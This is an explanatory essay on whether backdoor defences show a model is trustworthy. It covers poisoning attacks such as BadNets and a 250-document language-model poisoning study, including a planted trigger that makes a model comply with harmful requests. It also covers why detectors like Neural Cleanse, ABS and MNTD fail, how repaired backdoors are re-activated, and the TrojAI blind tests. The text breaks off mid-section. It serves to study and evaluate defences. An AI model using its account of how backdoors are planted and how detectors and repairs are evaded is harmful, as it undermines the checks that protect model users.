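# Do backdoor defences show that an AI model can be trusted? The evidence and what it proves

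## What backdoors are, and what a defence is said to show

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Someone with access to the examples, the training process or the weights can therefore plant a behaviour, and users have no written list of the model's rules to check for it. Backdoor defences are methods for finding backdoors or stopping them from working.

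Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate defences, date the first backdoor attacks to 2017 and the first defences to 2018. But *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits a researcher named Geigel with a neural-network trojan in 2013, and Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) had already tested three defences in *Neural Trojans*.

### A stop sign and 250 documents

The standard image example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US traffic signs on photographs and altered copies of some of them. The copies showed a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and stop signs with the square were labelled "speed limit". Planting a backdoor through the training data is called poisoning, and the altered share of the data is the poisoning rate. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square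 as speed-limit signs. This is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which a model shows the planted behaviour. Its clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs that a model handles correctly, averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. Gu and his co-authors then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

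A customer who has paid for this classifier runs it on a validation set, images with known labels that the trainer never saw, and accepts the model if its accuracy is high enough. None of those images has a yellow square on it, so the only visible difference from a clean model is 0.7 of a percentage point in accuracy. When the trigger was a picture of a flower, the backdoored model scored slightly better than the clean one. A larger validation set would not help, because more ordinary photographs would only give a more exact measure of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

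In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a language model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on up to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. When the trigger was present, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose by more than 200; a rise of 50 already means the writing is visibly degraded. The researchers chose gibberish, which is harmless, because they could measure it early in training. They also planted a switch from English to German and, in the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, a trigger that made the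 model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

The attackers in these two examples can change very different things. Gu and colleagues assume a hostile contractor who trains the model and can add examples, change the training settings or set the weights by hand. Souly and colleagues assume an outsider who can alter only a fixed number of training documents. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes a less common route, in which the attacker alters the model's architecture, the layout of its components.

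Ordinary testing fails against all of these attackers, for reasons that Liu and colleagues set out early. The buyer has only legitimate data to test with and no clean copy of the same model to compare against. Since every such model makes some mistakes, a strange output does not prove tampering. The trigger is also hard to guess, because it need not be a sticker or a phrase. *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that need several phrases to appear together, and others that respond to a topic or to sentence structure.

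### What defences do, and what they need

Defenders can intervene at several points, each of which requires different access. The table draws on *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) and the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025).

| Defence | What the defender does | What the defender must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | Removes suspicious examples before training | The training data, sometimes also a set known to be clean |
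| Robust training | Limits how far any one example can move the weights | The training data and control of the training run |
| Inspecting the finished model | Analyses the weights or searches for a trigger, then gives a verdict | Usually the weights; often some clean inputs or a collection of reference models |
| Repairing the model | Retrains it, or prunes the parts that seem to carry the backdoor | The weights, permission to change them, and usually clean data |
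| Screening inputs | Rejects or alters suspicious inputs while the model is in use | Control over what reaches the model, and examples of ordinary input |

Inspection and input screening are forms of detection. Inspection checks a model for a backdoor, and input screening checks an input for a trigger. Repair is a form of removal. It changes the model or the way it runs so that the backdoor stops working. Removal does not require detection, because an owner can retrain a model on clean data as a precaution without ever learning whether it had a backdoor.

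The best-known form of inspection is trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that makes the suspect model misbehave. Cina and colleagues explain it with a model that tells dogs from parrots. The defender, who has the model's weights and a few clean pictures, searches for a change to the pictures that makes the model label dogs as parrots. If someone has planted a yellow sticker as the trigger, the search will probably return something like a yellow sticker, small and in one place. In a clean model, the change needed is scattered over almost the whole picture. The method rests on the assumption that the trigger is a compact, fixed pattern, so it is poorly suited to triggers such as a topic or a style of writing. NIST notes that most defences come from work on image classifiers with fixed triggers.

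Which of these defences is available depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker and the defender can each see, change and know. Filtering is useless against a hostile contractor, because the contractor poisons a different copy of the data from the one the customer checks. Robust training is also unavailable, because the contractor runs the training. Researchers commonly distinguish white-box access (weights, data and training procedure all open), black-box access (inputs and outputs only) and grey-box access (everything between). Abad and colleagues point out that, across all three, the literature usually assumes the defender has a set of clean data that the attacker has not touched. A firm that downloads a model trained on web text may find such data hard to get.

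A threat model must also state whether the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attacker knows about it and designs the backdoor to evade it. For instance, an attacker who expects trigger inversion can plant a trigger that is harder to reconstruct. Security engineers have long held that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Yet Cina and colleagues judge tests against adaptive attackers to be rare, and Abad and colleagues found them to be rare in the 183 defence papers they surveyed.

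### Scoring a detector

A detector can fail by missing a backdoor or by raising a false alarm. Its false positive rate is the share of clean models or clean inputs that it flags. Liu and colleagues built an input screen that caught 99.8% of triggers at a false positive rate of 12.2%. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, then out of 100,000 inputs the screen catches nearly all of the 100 triggered ones but also flags about 12,200 ordinary ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so whoever handles the alarms will soon stop taking them seriously.

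Most detectors give each model a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a model counts as suspect. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the ROC-AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models flagged. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

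A detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still miss a backdoored model at every usable threshold. Suppose it is tested on ten backdoored models and ten clean ones, which make 100 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. It scores nine of the backdoored models above every clean model and the tenth below every clean model. It therefore orders 90 pairs correctly and has an ROC-AUC of 0.90, but any threshold low enough to flag the tenth model also flags all the clean ones. If an adaptive attacker built that tenth model, the detector's success on the other nine gives little reassurance.

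### A repair that works, and fifty tries

Studies of repairs usually report ASR and clean accuracy before and after the repair. Suppose a repair reduces a backdoored model's ASR from 98% to 4% and its clean accuracy from 70% to 68%. The backdoor has almost stopped working, and the model makes two more mistakes in every hundred ordinary inputs. Real results are similar. When Liu and colleagues retrained a trojaned model on legitimate data, its ASR fell from over 99% to below 6%, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 96%.

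Four per cent is the chance per try, however, and an attacker may have many tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of 50 fail is 0.96 multiplied by itself 50 times, about 0.13. So the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87.

With 17 tries, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance to 5% over 50 tries, the repair would have to lower the attack success rate to about 0.1%.

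The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and if they aren't, the true chance could be higher or lower. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so repeating one picture gains nothing, and the 4% may be a fixed group of pictures on which the trigger still works. In that case, an attacker who finds out which pictures those are can succeed every time, and one without access to any of them never will. The formula is a better fit for a language model that picks its words partly at random. How much the 87% matters also depends on what one success is worth and on whether anybody notices 49 failures. A single success would be enough for the spy in Liu and colleagues' example, whom a backdoored face-recognition system lets into a building.

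### From a working defence to a trusted model

Developers of defences often describe their results in the language of trust. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner meant to find backdoored models and "improve overall trust in AI systems". The company is careful about the limits: the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and should serve as one component among several. Still, a reader who hears that a model has passed a scan, or that a repair has worked, is likely to conclude that the model is safe to rely on. That conclusion runs through four separate claims:

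1. The tested trigger no longer works.
2. No trigger works.
3. Nobody has planted hidden behaviour in the model.
4. The model can be trusted.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

A low ASR after repair is evidence that the tested trigger no longer works, although the 50 tries show that a trigger with a low ASR can still work. It does not show that no trigger works, which is a claim about every possible input. Close variants of the tested trigger, for example, may also set off the behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored language models, and Microsoft found that in some models a single token of the original trigger was enough. But when Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking triggers on their poisoned models, these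 mostly did not set off the behaviour. The range of variants that activate a backdoor evidently differs between models, so testers have to measure it for each one.

A second backdoor with an unrelated trigger is harder to find, because the tester does not know what to look for. Finding nothing is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, unless someone has measured how often the search misses one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the planted trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, to see whether traces of the backdoor would appear. Only one text was related to it, a question about a Harry Potter title, and that question would not have triggered the backdoor.

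The claim that nobody has planted hidden behaviour in a model is different from the claim that no trigger works, and either can be true when the other is false. Models can pick up working triggers that nobody planted, called natural trojans, from ordinary data. *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data) sets off planted behaviour. A buyer could try every possible input on such a model, see nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by adapting the model to their own business. Whether anyone planted a behaviour is a question about what people did, so the evidence has to come at least partly from records of who had access to the data, the training run and the weights. If a planted backdoor has been repaired, somebody had enough access to plant it and may have planted others. Reese and colleagues conclude that after a repair, defenders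 cannot be certain that the model is completely clean.

Finally, even if the records are complete and nobody has tampered with the model, whether it can be trusted depends on its intended use and on other properties besides freedom from backdoors. The repaired model in the toy example still gets 32 of every 100 ordinary inputs wrong, and it would do so without an attacker. That error rate might be tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it is disqualifying in a car that has to recognise stop signs.

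## Benchmark scores in published papers, and what re-tests found

Most of the evidence that backdoor defences work comes from the people who invented them. A research group proposes a defence, plants backdoors in some models, applies the defence, and reports ASR and clean accuracy before and after. The images and models usually come from a benchmark, which is a public dataset or test suite that many groups use so that readers can compare results.

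Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security, and recorded how each group had tested its defence. They then ran some of the defences themselves, in about 3,000 experiments that took more than 170 days of computing time.

### Small pictures and old attacks

Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes and is much closer to what commercial image models handle.

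The attacks were also old. The newest of the five that researchers used most often dates from 2021. Most triggers were visible, and most attacks gave the poisoned images wrong labels, which a person checking the data could notice. Researchers seldom tried clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct.

Many papers also omit figures that a user would want. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers gave an attack success rate (ASR) and 48% gave clean accuracy; at security conferences, the shares were about 80% and 39%. Without clean accuracy, a reader cannot tell whether the defended model still does its job. Nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the attacks were, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor, which an owner who applies it as a precaution may well have.

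The survey contradicts itself on how often researchers test defences against adaptive attackers. Its introduction says they "almost never" do, but its own count found such tests in about 58% of papers (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The count is better evidence because it comes from the paper-by-paper record, so these tests appear to be fairly common. However, the count doesn't measure how thorough the tests were, and even a brief attempt by researchers to break their own defence would be included.

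### One defence on two datasets

For their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a separate dataset from CIFAR-10 with images of the same size but 100 classes. They trained four architectures, planted backdoors with five attacks, and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. They also ran every defence on unpoisoned data. The table shows four of the defences at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over architectures and attacks.

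| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Picks out a clean part of the data before training | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| NAD | Retunes the finished model | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | Steers the backdoor into a replaceable part of the network | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
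| Spectral Signatures | Filters out suspicious training examples | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |

Metasift is the best defence in the table on ImageNet-1K. Its clean accuracy is about the same as the same architectures reach with no attack and no defence (69% on average), and the backdoors almost stop working. On CIFAR-100, undefended models average about 80% accuracy, but a model defended with Metasift misclassifies seven of every eight images. The backdoor also survives, and its ASR rises from 8% when the attacker has altered 0.5% of the data to 68% when the attacker has altered 20%.

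The averages for the two datasets do not cover quite the same attacks, because two of the five barely worked on ImageNet-1K even without a defence. This may make the ASR figures for ImageNet-1K look better than they should, but it cannot explain the gap in accuracy, since Metasift's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only 12.6% even without any poisoning.

NAD is among the better defences on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K its clean accuracy is 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Its ASR of 50% is also uninformative, because it is the same on unpoisoned data. Presumably each ruined model gives every picture the same label, which is sometimes the one the attacker wanted. A buyer who looked only at the CIFAR-100 results would choose NAD over Metasift, but the ImageNet-1K results favour Metasift.

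Abad and colleagues also tried to measure consistency. For each experiment, they took a defence's ASR on each dataset and calculated the average distance of these values from their mean. Suppose a defence leaves ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60% on three datasets. The mean is 30%, the distances from it are 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is 20. Three defences scored close to zero, but a defence can get a consistently low ASR by ruining the model each time. I-BAU's clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K is only 1% to 2%, and Trap and Replace's is 15%. The third defence, PDB, failed to run on that dataset.

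The attack success rate (ASR) before the defence matters just as much. On undefended CIFAR-100 models, BadNets, the patch attack from the stop-sign example, succeeded on more than 97% of triggered inputs. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, succeeded on only 34% to 48%. An ASR of 35% after a defence is therefore a large improvement against BadNets but might be no improvement against WaNet. Many papers don't report the ASR before the defence.

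Repeating the same experiment can give a different result. Abad and colleagues ran one setting (BadNets, CIFAR-100, one architecture, 0.5% poisoning) ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single reported run may therefore be a lucky one. A defence that copes with hard attacks may also fail against easy ones. Incompatibility Clustering left BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks, with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

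### Is it fair to test a defence untuned?

The study has limits, most of which Abad and colleagues state. They ran experiments only on images, surveyed no journals, and tested 16 of 183 defences (15 by another count in the same paper). They also left every defence at the default settings in its published code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but admit that it probably made several defences look worse than they are.

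An inventor whose method did badly can object that nobody tuned it to the new data. This objection is stronger for low accuracy than for a high ASR. Any owner with some labelled clean images would notice that accuracy had fallen to 12%, and would change the settings or abandon the method, so a competent user would probably do better than Metasift's result on CIFAR-100. But the owner does not have the trigger, so cannot see that a backdoor still works. Researchers can tune a defence until the ASR is low only because they planted the backdoor themselves. For ASR, results at default settings may therefore be closer to real use than the tuned results in the original papers.

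The study ends with eleven recommendations. Researchers should publish their code, as about 80% already do. They should test on varied datasets, architectures and attacks, since variety matters more than number, and should include both simple and adaptive attacks. The attacks should also hide in different places, because a trigger invisible in the picture may still leave obvious traces in the model's internal activity. Researchers should report run time and the effect on models without a backdoor, and should repeat each experiment and report the spread of results. The study also calls for more work on defences that act before or during training, because nearly 60% of existing ones act only on the finished model. In an appendix, Abad and colleagues add that researchers should put as much effort into tuning rival defences as their own, and that the field should maintain a public list of baseline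 results.

### Detectors that fail without an adaptive attacker

Defences predictably do worse against attacks their inventors never considered. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) ran a milder test in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They took three well-known detectors that inspect finished models. For two of them, they used the easiest kind of backdoor to find, a white patch covering 3.5% of the picture that makes the model assign any image to one fixed class. For the third, they generated triggers with the detector's own published code. They then changed ordinary settings such as the number of classes or the length of training.

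Neural Cleanse is the classic trigger-inversion method. It reconstructs one pattern for every class and uses an anomaly index to check whether the smallest is out of line with the rest:

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

Neural Cleanse flags a model whose index is above 2. If a model has only two classes, and the two patterns have sizes 10 and 100, the median is 55, both sizes lie 45 away from it, and the index is 45 ÷ (1.4826 × 45), or 0.67. The distance from the median cancels in the same way for any two unequal sizes, so the index is always 0.67. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model, such as one that reads a scan and answers "tumour" or "no tumour", whether or not it has a backdoor.

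Neural Cleanse can also fail on deep networks. Qiu and colleagues trained four large architectures on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, with one clean and one backdoored model for each of the eight combinations. The backdoors had attack success rates above 99%. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in one combination, flagged both in two, and passed both in the remaining five. The patterns it reconstructed from deeper networks looked less like the trigger and more like the target class. With only one pair of models per combination, the experiment gives a rough idea of how often the detector fails on deep networks, whereas the two-class result is a proof and doesn't depend on a sample of models.

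The detector ABS stimulates individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, and looks for ones that drive the output towards a single class. It then uses those neurons to reconstruct a trigger, and flags the model if the trigger works on more than 88% of inputs. ABS caught backdoors when half the training data was poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 11% it missed them, with scores close to those of clean models, although the ASR was still over 99%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons, so that no single one stands out. Since 11% is already high for real poisoning, ABS seems to work mainly against attackers who poison more data than they need to. In a second test, Qiu and colleagues kept the backdoored model's weights close to those of a clean model, and ABS failed again. They do not count this as an adaptive attack, but it is close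 to one because it targets the assumption ABS relies on.

MNTD's user trains thousands of small "shadow" models, some clean and some backdoored, then trains a meta-classifier to tell them apart by their outputs. Its inventors reported good ROC-AUC values, which don't depend on a threshold, but checking a single model requires one. When Qiu and colleagues set the threshold using the shadow models, accuracy on 256 clean and 256 backdoored test models was about 50%, no better than chance. The test models had been trained on 25 times as much data as the shadow models and got much higher scores, so apparently nearly all of them were above the threshold.

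The ROC-AUC was also fragile. In one test it fell from 96% to 50% when the clean models had eight passes through their training data instead of four. Qiu and colleagues then trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored models to completion, using a larger architecture. The ROC-AUC was 43%, and it dropped to 13% when the clean models had twice as much training as the backdoored ones, which means that MNTD usually ranked the clean model in a pair as more suspicious. Their explanation is that the meta-classifier had learned to recognise thorough training. The shadow models used to train it were only half trained, but the backdoored ones had always learned their backdoor well, so signs of thorough training were associated with backdoors. This is detector overfitting, in which a detector learns an incidental feature of the models it was trained on. MNTD also requires a lot of computation. Its 4,096 shadow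 models took 14 hours to train, whereas a full-sized image model took about one, so a buyer with the resources to run MNTD might do better to train the model themselves.

A journal version, *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2023), adds failure cases for SCAn, a detector that inspects data instead of models. It lists five factors behind the failures, none of which requires the attacker to know about the detector: two-class tasks, the poisoning rate, model complexity, the need to judge a single model, and sensitivity to settings.

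The detectors can still be useful despite these results. Qiu and colleagues rate Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three model inspectors and say that it works in common cases within its threat model. But a user gets the same "no backdoor found" result whether the detector is working properly or is incapable of finding a backdoor, as with a two-class model. The user can distinguish these cases only by testing the detector on similar models with known backdoors.

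### What remains after a repair

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, asked whether a repair that stops the original trigger from working also removes the backdoor behind it. They devised a measure, the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares a repaired model with the backdoored model it came from and with a clean model. The calculation has three steps:

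1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons that react most to the trigger.
2. Show triggered images to all three models, and measure how similar the activity of these neurons in the repaired model, and in the clean model, is to their activity in the backdoored model.
3. Rescale the result so that the clean model gets 0 and the backdoored model gets 1, and average over the layers.

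For a single layer the formula is

(S_repaired − S_clean) ÷ (1 − S_clean),

where S is a model's similarity to the backdoored one. If the clean model has a similarity of 0.3 and the repaired model 0.8, the coefficient is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. By this measure the repaired model is much nearer to the backdoored model than to the clean one, even if its ASR is close to zero.

Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in the repairs they examined. Coefficients stayed high while ASRs were low, and they concluded that the backdoors were dormant. But a repaired model is a modified copy of the backdoored one, whereas the clean model was trained separately, so part of the similarity may be inherited and unrelated to the backdoor. A defender also cannot calculate the coefficient, because it requires the trigger and a clean counterpart of the model.

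Zhu and colleagues tested the repaired models more directly, by looking for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again. They considered both an attacker who can read the model's weights and one who can only submit images and see the scores, up to 10,000 times per image. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with one architecture. Before any repair, the average was 98.3%.

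| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, attacker reads the weights | Altered trigger, attacker only submits images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

The 57.2% for Neural Cleanse, which can repair models as well as detect backdoors, combines two very different results. The ASR fell below 3% for three of the attacks but did not change for the other four, presumably because the method found no trigger and so had nothing to repair.

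In a further experiment, the attacker had no access to the repaired model and used other repaired models to prepare the altered trigger. Average attack success rates were between 70% and 99.5%. The FT-SAM figures should be set aside because, for every attack, they match the I-BAU figures for an attacker who reads the weights, so one set is probably a copying error. This does not affect the results for the other four repairs.

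A larger problem with the table is that ordinary image classifiers are also easy to fool with small calculated changes to a picture, known as adversarial perturbations. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran their attack on clean models too. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could read the weights succeeded on 85% of inputs to a clean model, compared with 94% on repaired ones. For an attacker who could only submit images, the figures were 57% and 60%. Most of the effect in the table would thus have appeared without a backdoor. The difference is larger on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with more classes. There, success rose from 40% on clean models to 71% on repaired ones with access to the weights, and from 14% to 41% without. Repaired models seem easier to attack than clean ones, but by much less than the jump from 2% to 91% suggests.

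Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, reached a similar conclusion with better controls. They retrained repaired models for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. Models repaired with ANP and FST, two of the best methods, regained average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%. Clean models retrained the same way did not pick up the backdoor. Neither did models repaired by "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and retrains the model on triggered images with correct labels. The clean models had the same few triggered images to learn from, so the difference is good evidence that part of the backdoor had survived the other repairs.

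This kind of retraining requires access to the weights, so Min and colleagues also built an attack that changes only the input. An earlier version had fooled clean models too, so they designed this one to affect only models with a backdoor. It raised the attack success rate of repaired models by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models. That makes it a better test for remnants of a backdoor than the attack by Zhu and colleagues, although its success rate dropped to 32% when Min and colleagues used it on repairs it had not been prepared for.

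Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored original. With ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend. With exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored model made up over 80%. Their explanation is that ordinary repairs stop as soon as the ASR is low, which leaves the weights close enough to the backdoored model for a little retraining to restore the backdoor. Their own repair, Path-Aware Minimization, moves the weights further away. After the same retraining, its average ASR was between 1% and 7.5%, depending on dataset and architecture, but it lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. The traces of the backdoor that survive repair are therefore a weakness of particular repairs, and a better repair can largely remove them, at least against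 this test.

Later papers have also tested repairs by trying to re-activate the backdoor, with mixed results. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that a new repair kept the ASR after re-activation below 50% in half of the scenarios, about as good as FT-SAM and slightly worse than SAU. For models that handle both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that models repaired with existing pruning methods returned to a high ASR after retraining on as few as 50 poisoned samples, while the ASR rose much more slowly with the repair it proposes. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attempts to overwrite hidden backdoors in language-model agents with harmless ones removed the original in only 56 of 100 cases.

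Tests can also fail because of timing. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed that image models can pass most published scans when first downloaded and misbehave only after the user customises them.

### What a benchmark score supports

In the figures from Zhu and colleagues, SAU lowered the average ASR of the original triggers from 98% to 2% on CIFAR-10, with one architecture, seven known attacks, 10% of the training data poisoned and 5% of clean data available for the repair. This does not show that SAU removes backdoors in general, because changing any of these conditions could change the result, as the dataset did for Metasift, the number of classes for Neural Cleanse and the exact shape of the trigger for SAU itself. To say anything firm about attacks that nobody has run, a defender would need another kind of evidence, such as a certified accuracy, which is a proved minimum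 for all attacks within a stated bound.

Benchmarks are still useful despite these findings. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a field without a shared one, in which new attacks and defences appear quickly, each group compares its own with a handful of others under conditions it chooses, and nobody can tell whether the field is making progress. The benchmark provides a common implementation of 20 attacks and 32 defences, with a public leaderboard and models to download. The paper reports 11,492 evaluations, each testing an attack against a defence in a given setting. An earlier version gives the same total for 12 attacks and 16 defences, so the figure apparently excludes the methods added since.

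Shared tools also make it easier to find out that a defence is weak. Zhu and colleagues ran their re-activation experiments on BackdoorBench, as did Min and colleagues, which let both teams attack several defences under the same conditions without rebuilding each one from its paper. Abad and colleagues, who are highly critical of current practice, call for more standard protocols and community-maintained leaderboards.

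A good score is also evidence of how well a repair stops ordinary attackers. Suppose somebody poisoned a public dataset two years ago and now tries the trigger on a model that has since been repaired. In the best cases above, it works about twice in a hundred tries. To do better, the attacker has to realise that the model has been repaired and work out a new version of the trigger, either from other repaired models or by sending the model thousands of images. An operator can limit the number of queries, and may notice them. Zhu and colleagues found that adding random noise to each query also hampers the attack, but enough noise to matter greatly reduced accuracy. For FST, the strongest noise they tried cut the ASR to 58% and clean accuracy to 67%. Many attackers will not go to this trouble, so a repair with a good benchmark record is worth applying if the owner is mainly worried about them.

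An attacker can read the same leaderboard and start with attacks it leaves out. Developers of defences also know which attacks the test contains, so they can tune their methods to those attacks without meaning to.

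## Blind tests on withheld models: the TrojAI programme

Keeping the test models secret is one way to prevent this kind of tuning. If someone else plants the backdoors and runs the defence on models its inventors have never seen, the inventors cannot adjust settings until the scores look good or leave out attacks their method misses. This puts them in much the same position as a buyer, who does not know what an attacker has done.

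The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up such a test in a programme called TrojAI. Several research teams began building detectors in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added methods for repairing models. NIST ran the evaluation. Over the whole programme, the test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The threat model assumed that a buyer had outsourced the training, so the teams had to judge finished models without seeing the training data.

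### How the sealed test worked

The programme ran in rounds, each with models for one kind of task. The earliest models, in 2020, classified images of traffic signs. Later rounds covered text analysis, object detection, agents that learn simple games by trial and error, malware detection and finally language models with up to 9 billion weights. In most rounds NIST published a training set of models for the teams to develop their detectors on, and withheld a test set and a holdout set.

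Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the test set in a virtual machine with no network connection, and the team could not watch or intervene. The detector had to give the probability that each model was backdoored. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST did not send the teams the test models because researchers might then have solved the problem by hand, and IARPA wanted automated tools. Scores appeared on a public leaderboard, and a team could submit again roughly every 12 hours.

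Frequent resubmission can leak information, because a team can keep whatever changes raise its score and gradually fit its detector to test models it has never seen. The holdout set was meant to catch this. For an image round in February 2021, the test team ran the submitted detectors on all three sets and found that they did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set. Apparently, the teams had not fitted their detectors to the test set.

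The same comparison shows why withheld models matter. Three early entries from one team did very well on the public training set and poorly on both withheld sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training set but better on the withheld sets, and it was the first to reach the target for the round. If the team had published results only on its own models, it would have picked one of the earlier entries as its best.

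The choice of score also affected what the teams worked on. At first NIST used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a model the probability p of being backdoored, the penalty is

−ln(p) for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one.

A detector that always answers 0.5 is penalised 0.69 points per model, and the target in the early rounds was half that. A detector that gives a clean model a probability of 0.999 is penalised 6.9 points, while one that answers 0.9 is penalised only 2.3, though both made the same mistake. Teams therefore spent much of their effort adjusting probabilities. In a round on PDF malware classifiers, the entry with the lowest penalty (0.147) gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92, and had a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another entry separated clean from backdoored models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but its penalty was 0.244. NIST later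 made ROC-AUC the main score. This removed the incentive to adjust probabilities, but teams also no longer had to choose a good threshold, which a buyer still needs.

### Looking for traces in the weights

The teams developed two main kinds of detector. Weight analysis examines a model's numbers without running the model at all:

1. Collect reference models for the same task, some clean and some backdoored.
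2. For each layer of each model, calculate summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights are spread.
3. Train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these figures.
4. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

A backdoor can leave traces in a model's weights. If a trigger makes the model classify every image as a speed-limit sign, for example, the final layer must give that class the highest score whatever else the image shows, and the weights leading to that class tend to add up to an unusually large total.

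Weight analysis is fast. One team's detector checked all the models in the PDF round in about ten minutes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but its ROC-AUC was 0.72 on a later malware round. Reese and colleagues conclude that the approach works best on small models with a good reference collection, since a large network has many nearly redundant weights, which can conceal a backdoor.

A detector's accuracy also depends on how the models were made. Two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so a detector that compares weights position by position may pick up differences that don't affect the calculation. One team dealt with this by sorting each layer's weights by size. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one type of image model in round 11. Most models in the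 TrojAI rounds that this team used had started from the same published weights, so their neurons were already in the same order and sorting threw away useful information.

### Looking for the trigger

Reese and colleagues consider the other approach, trigger inversion, arguably the most successful in the competition, especially as the models grew. It takes far more computing time than weight-based detection, which gives only a probability, but when it succeeds, the buyer gets the trigger itself and can test it.

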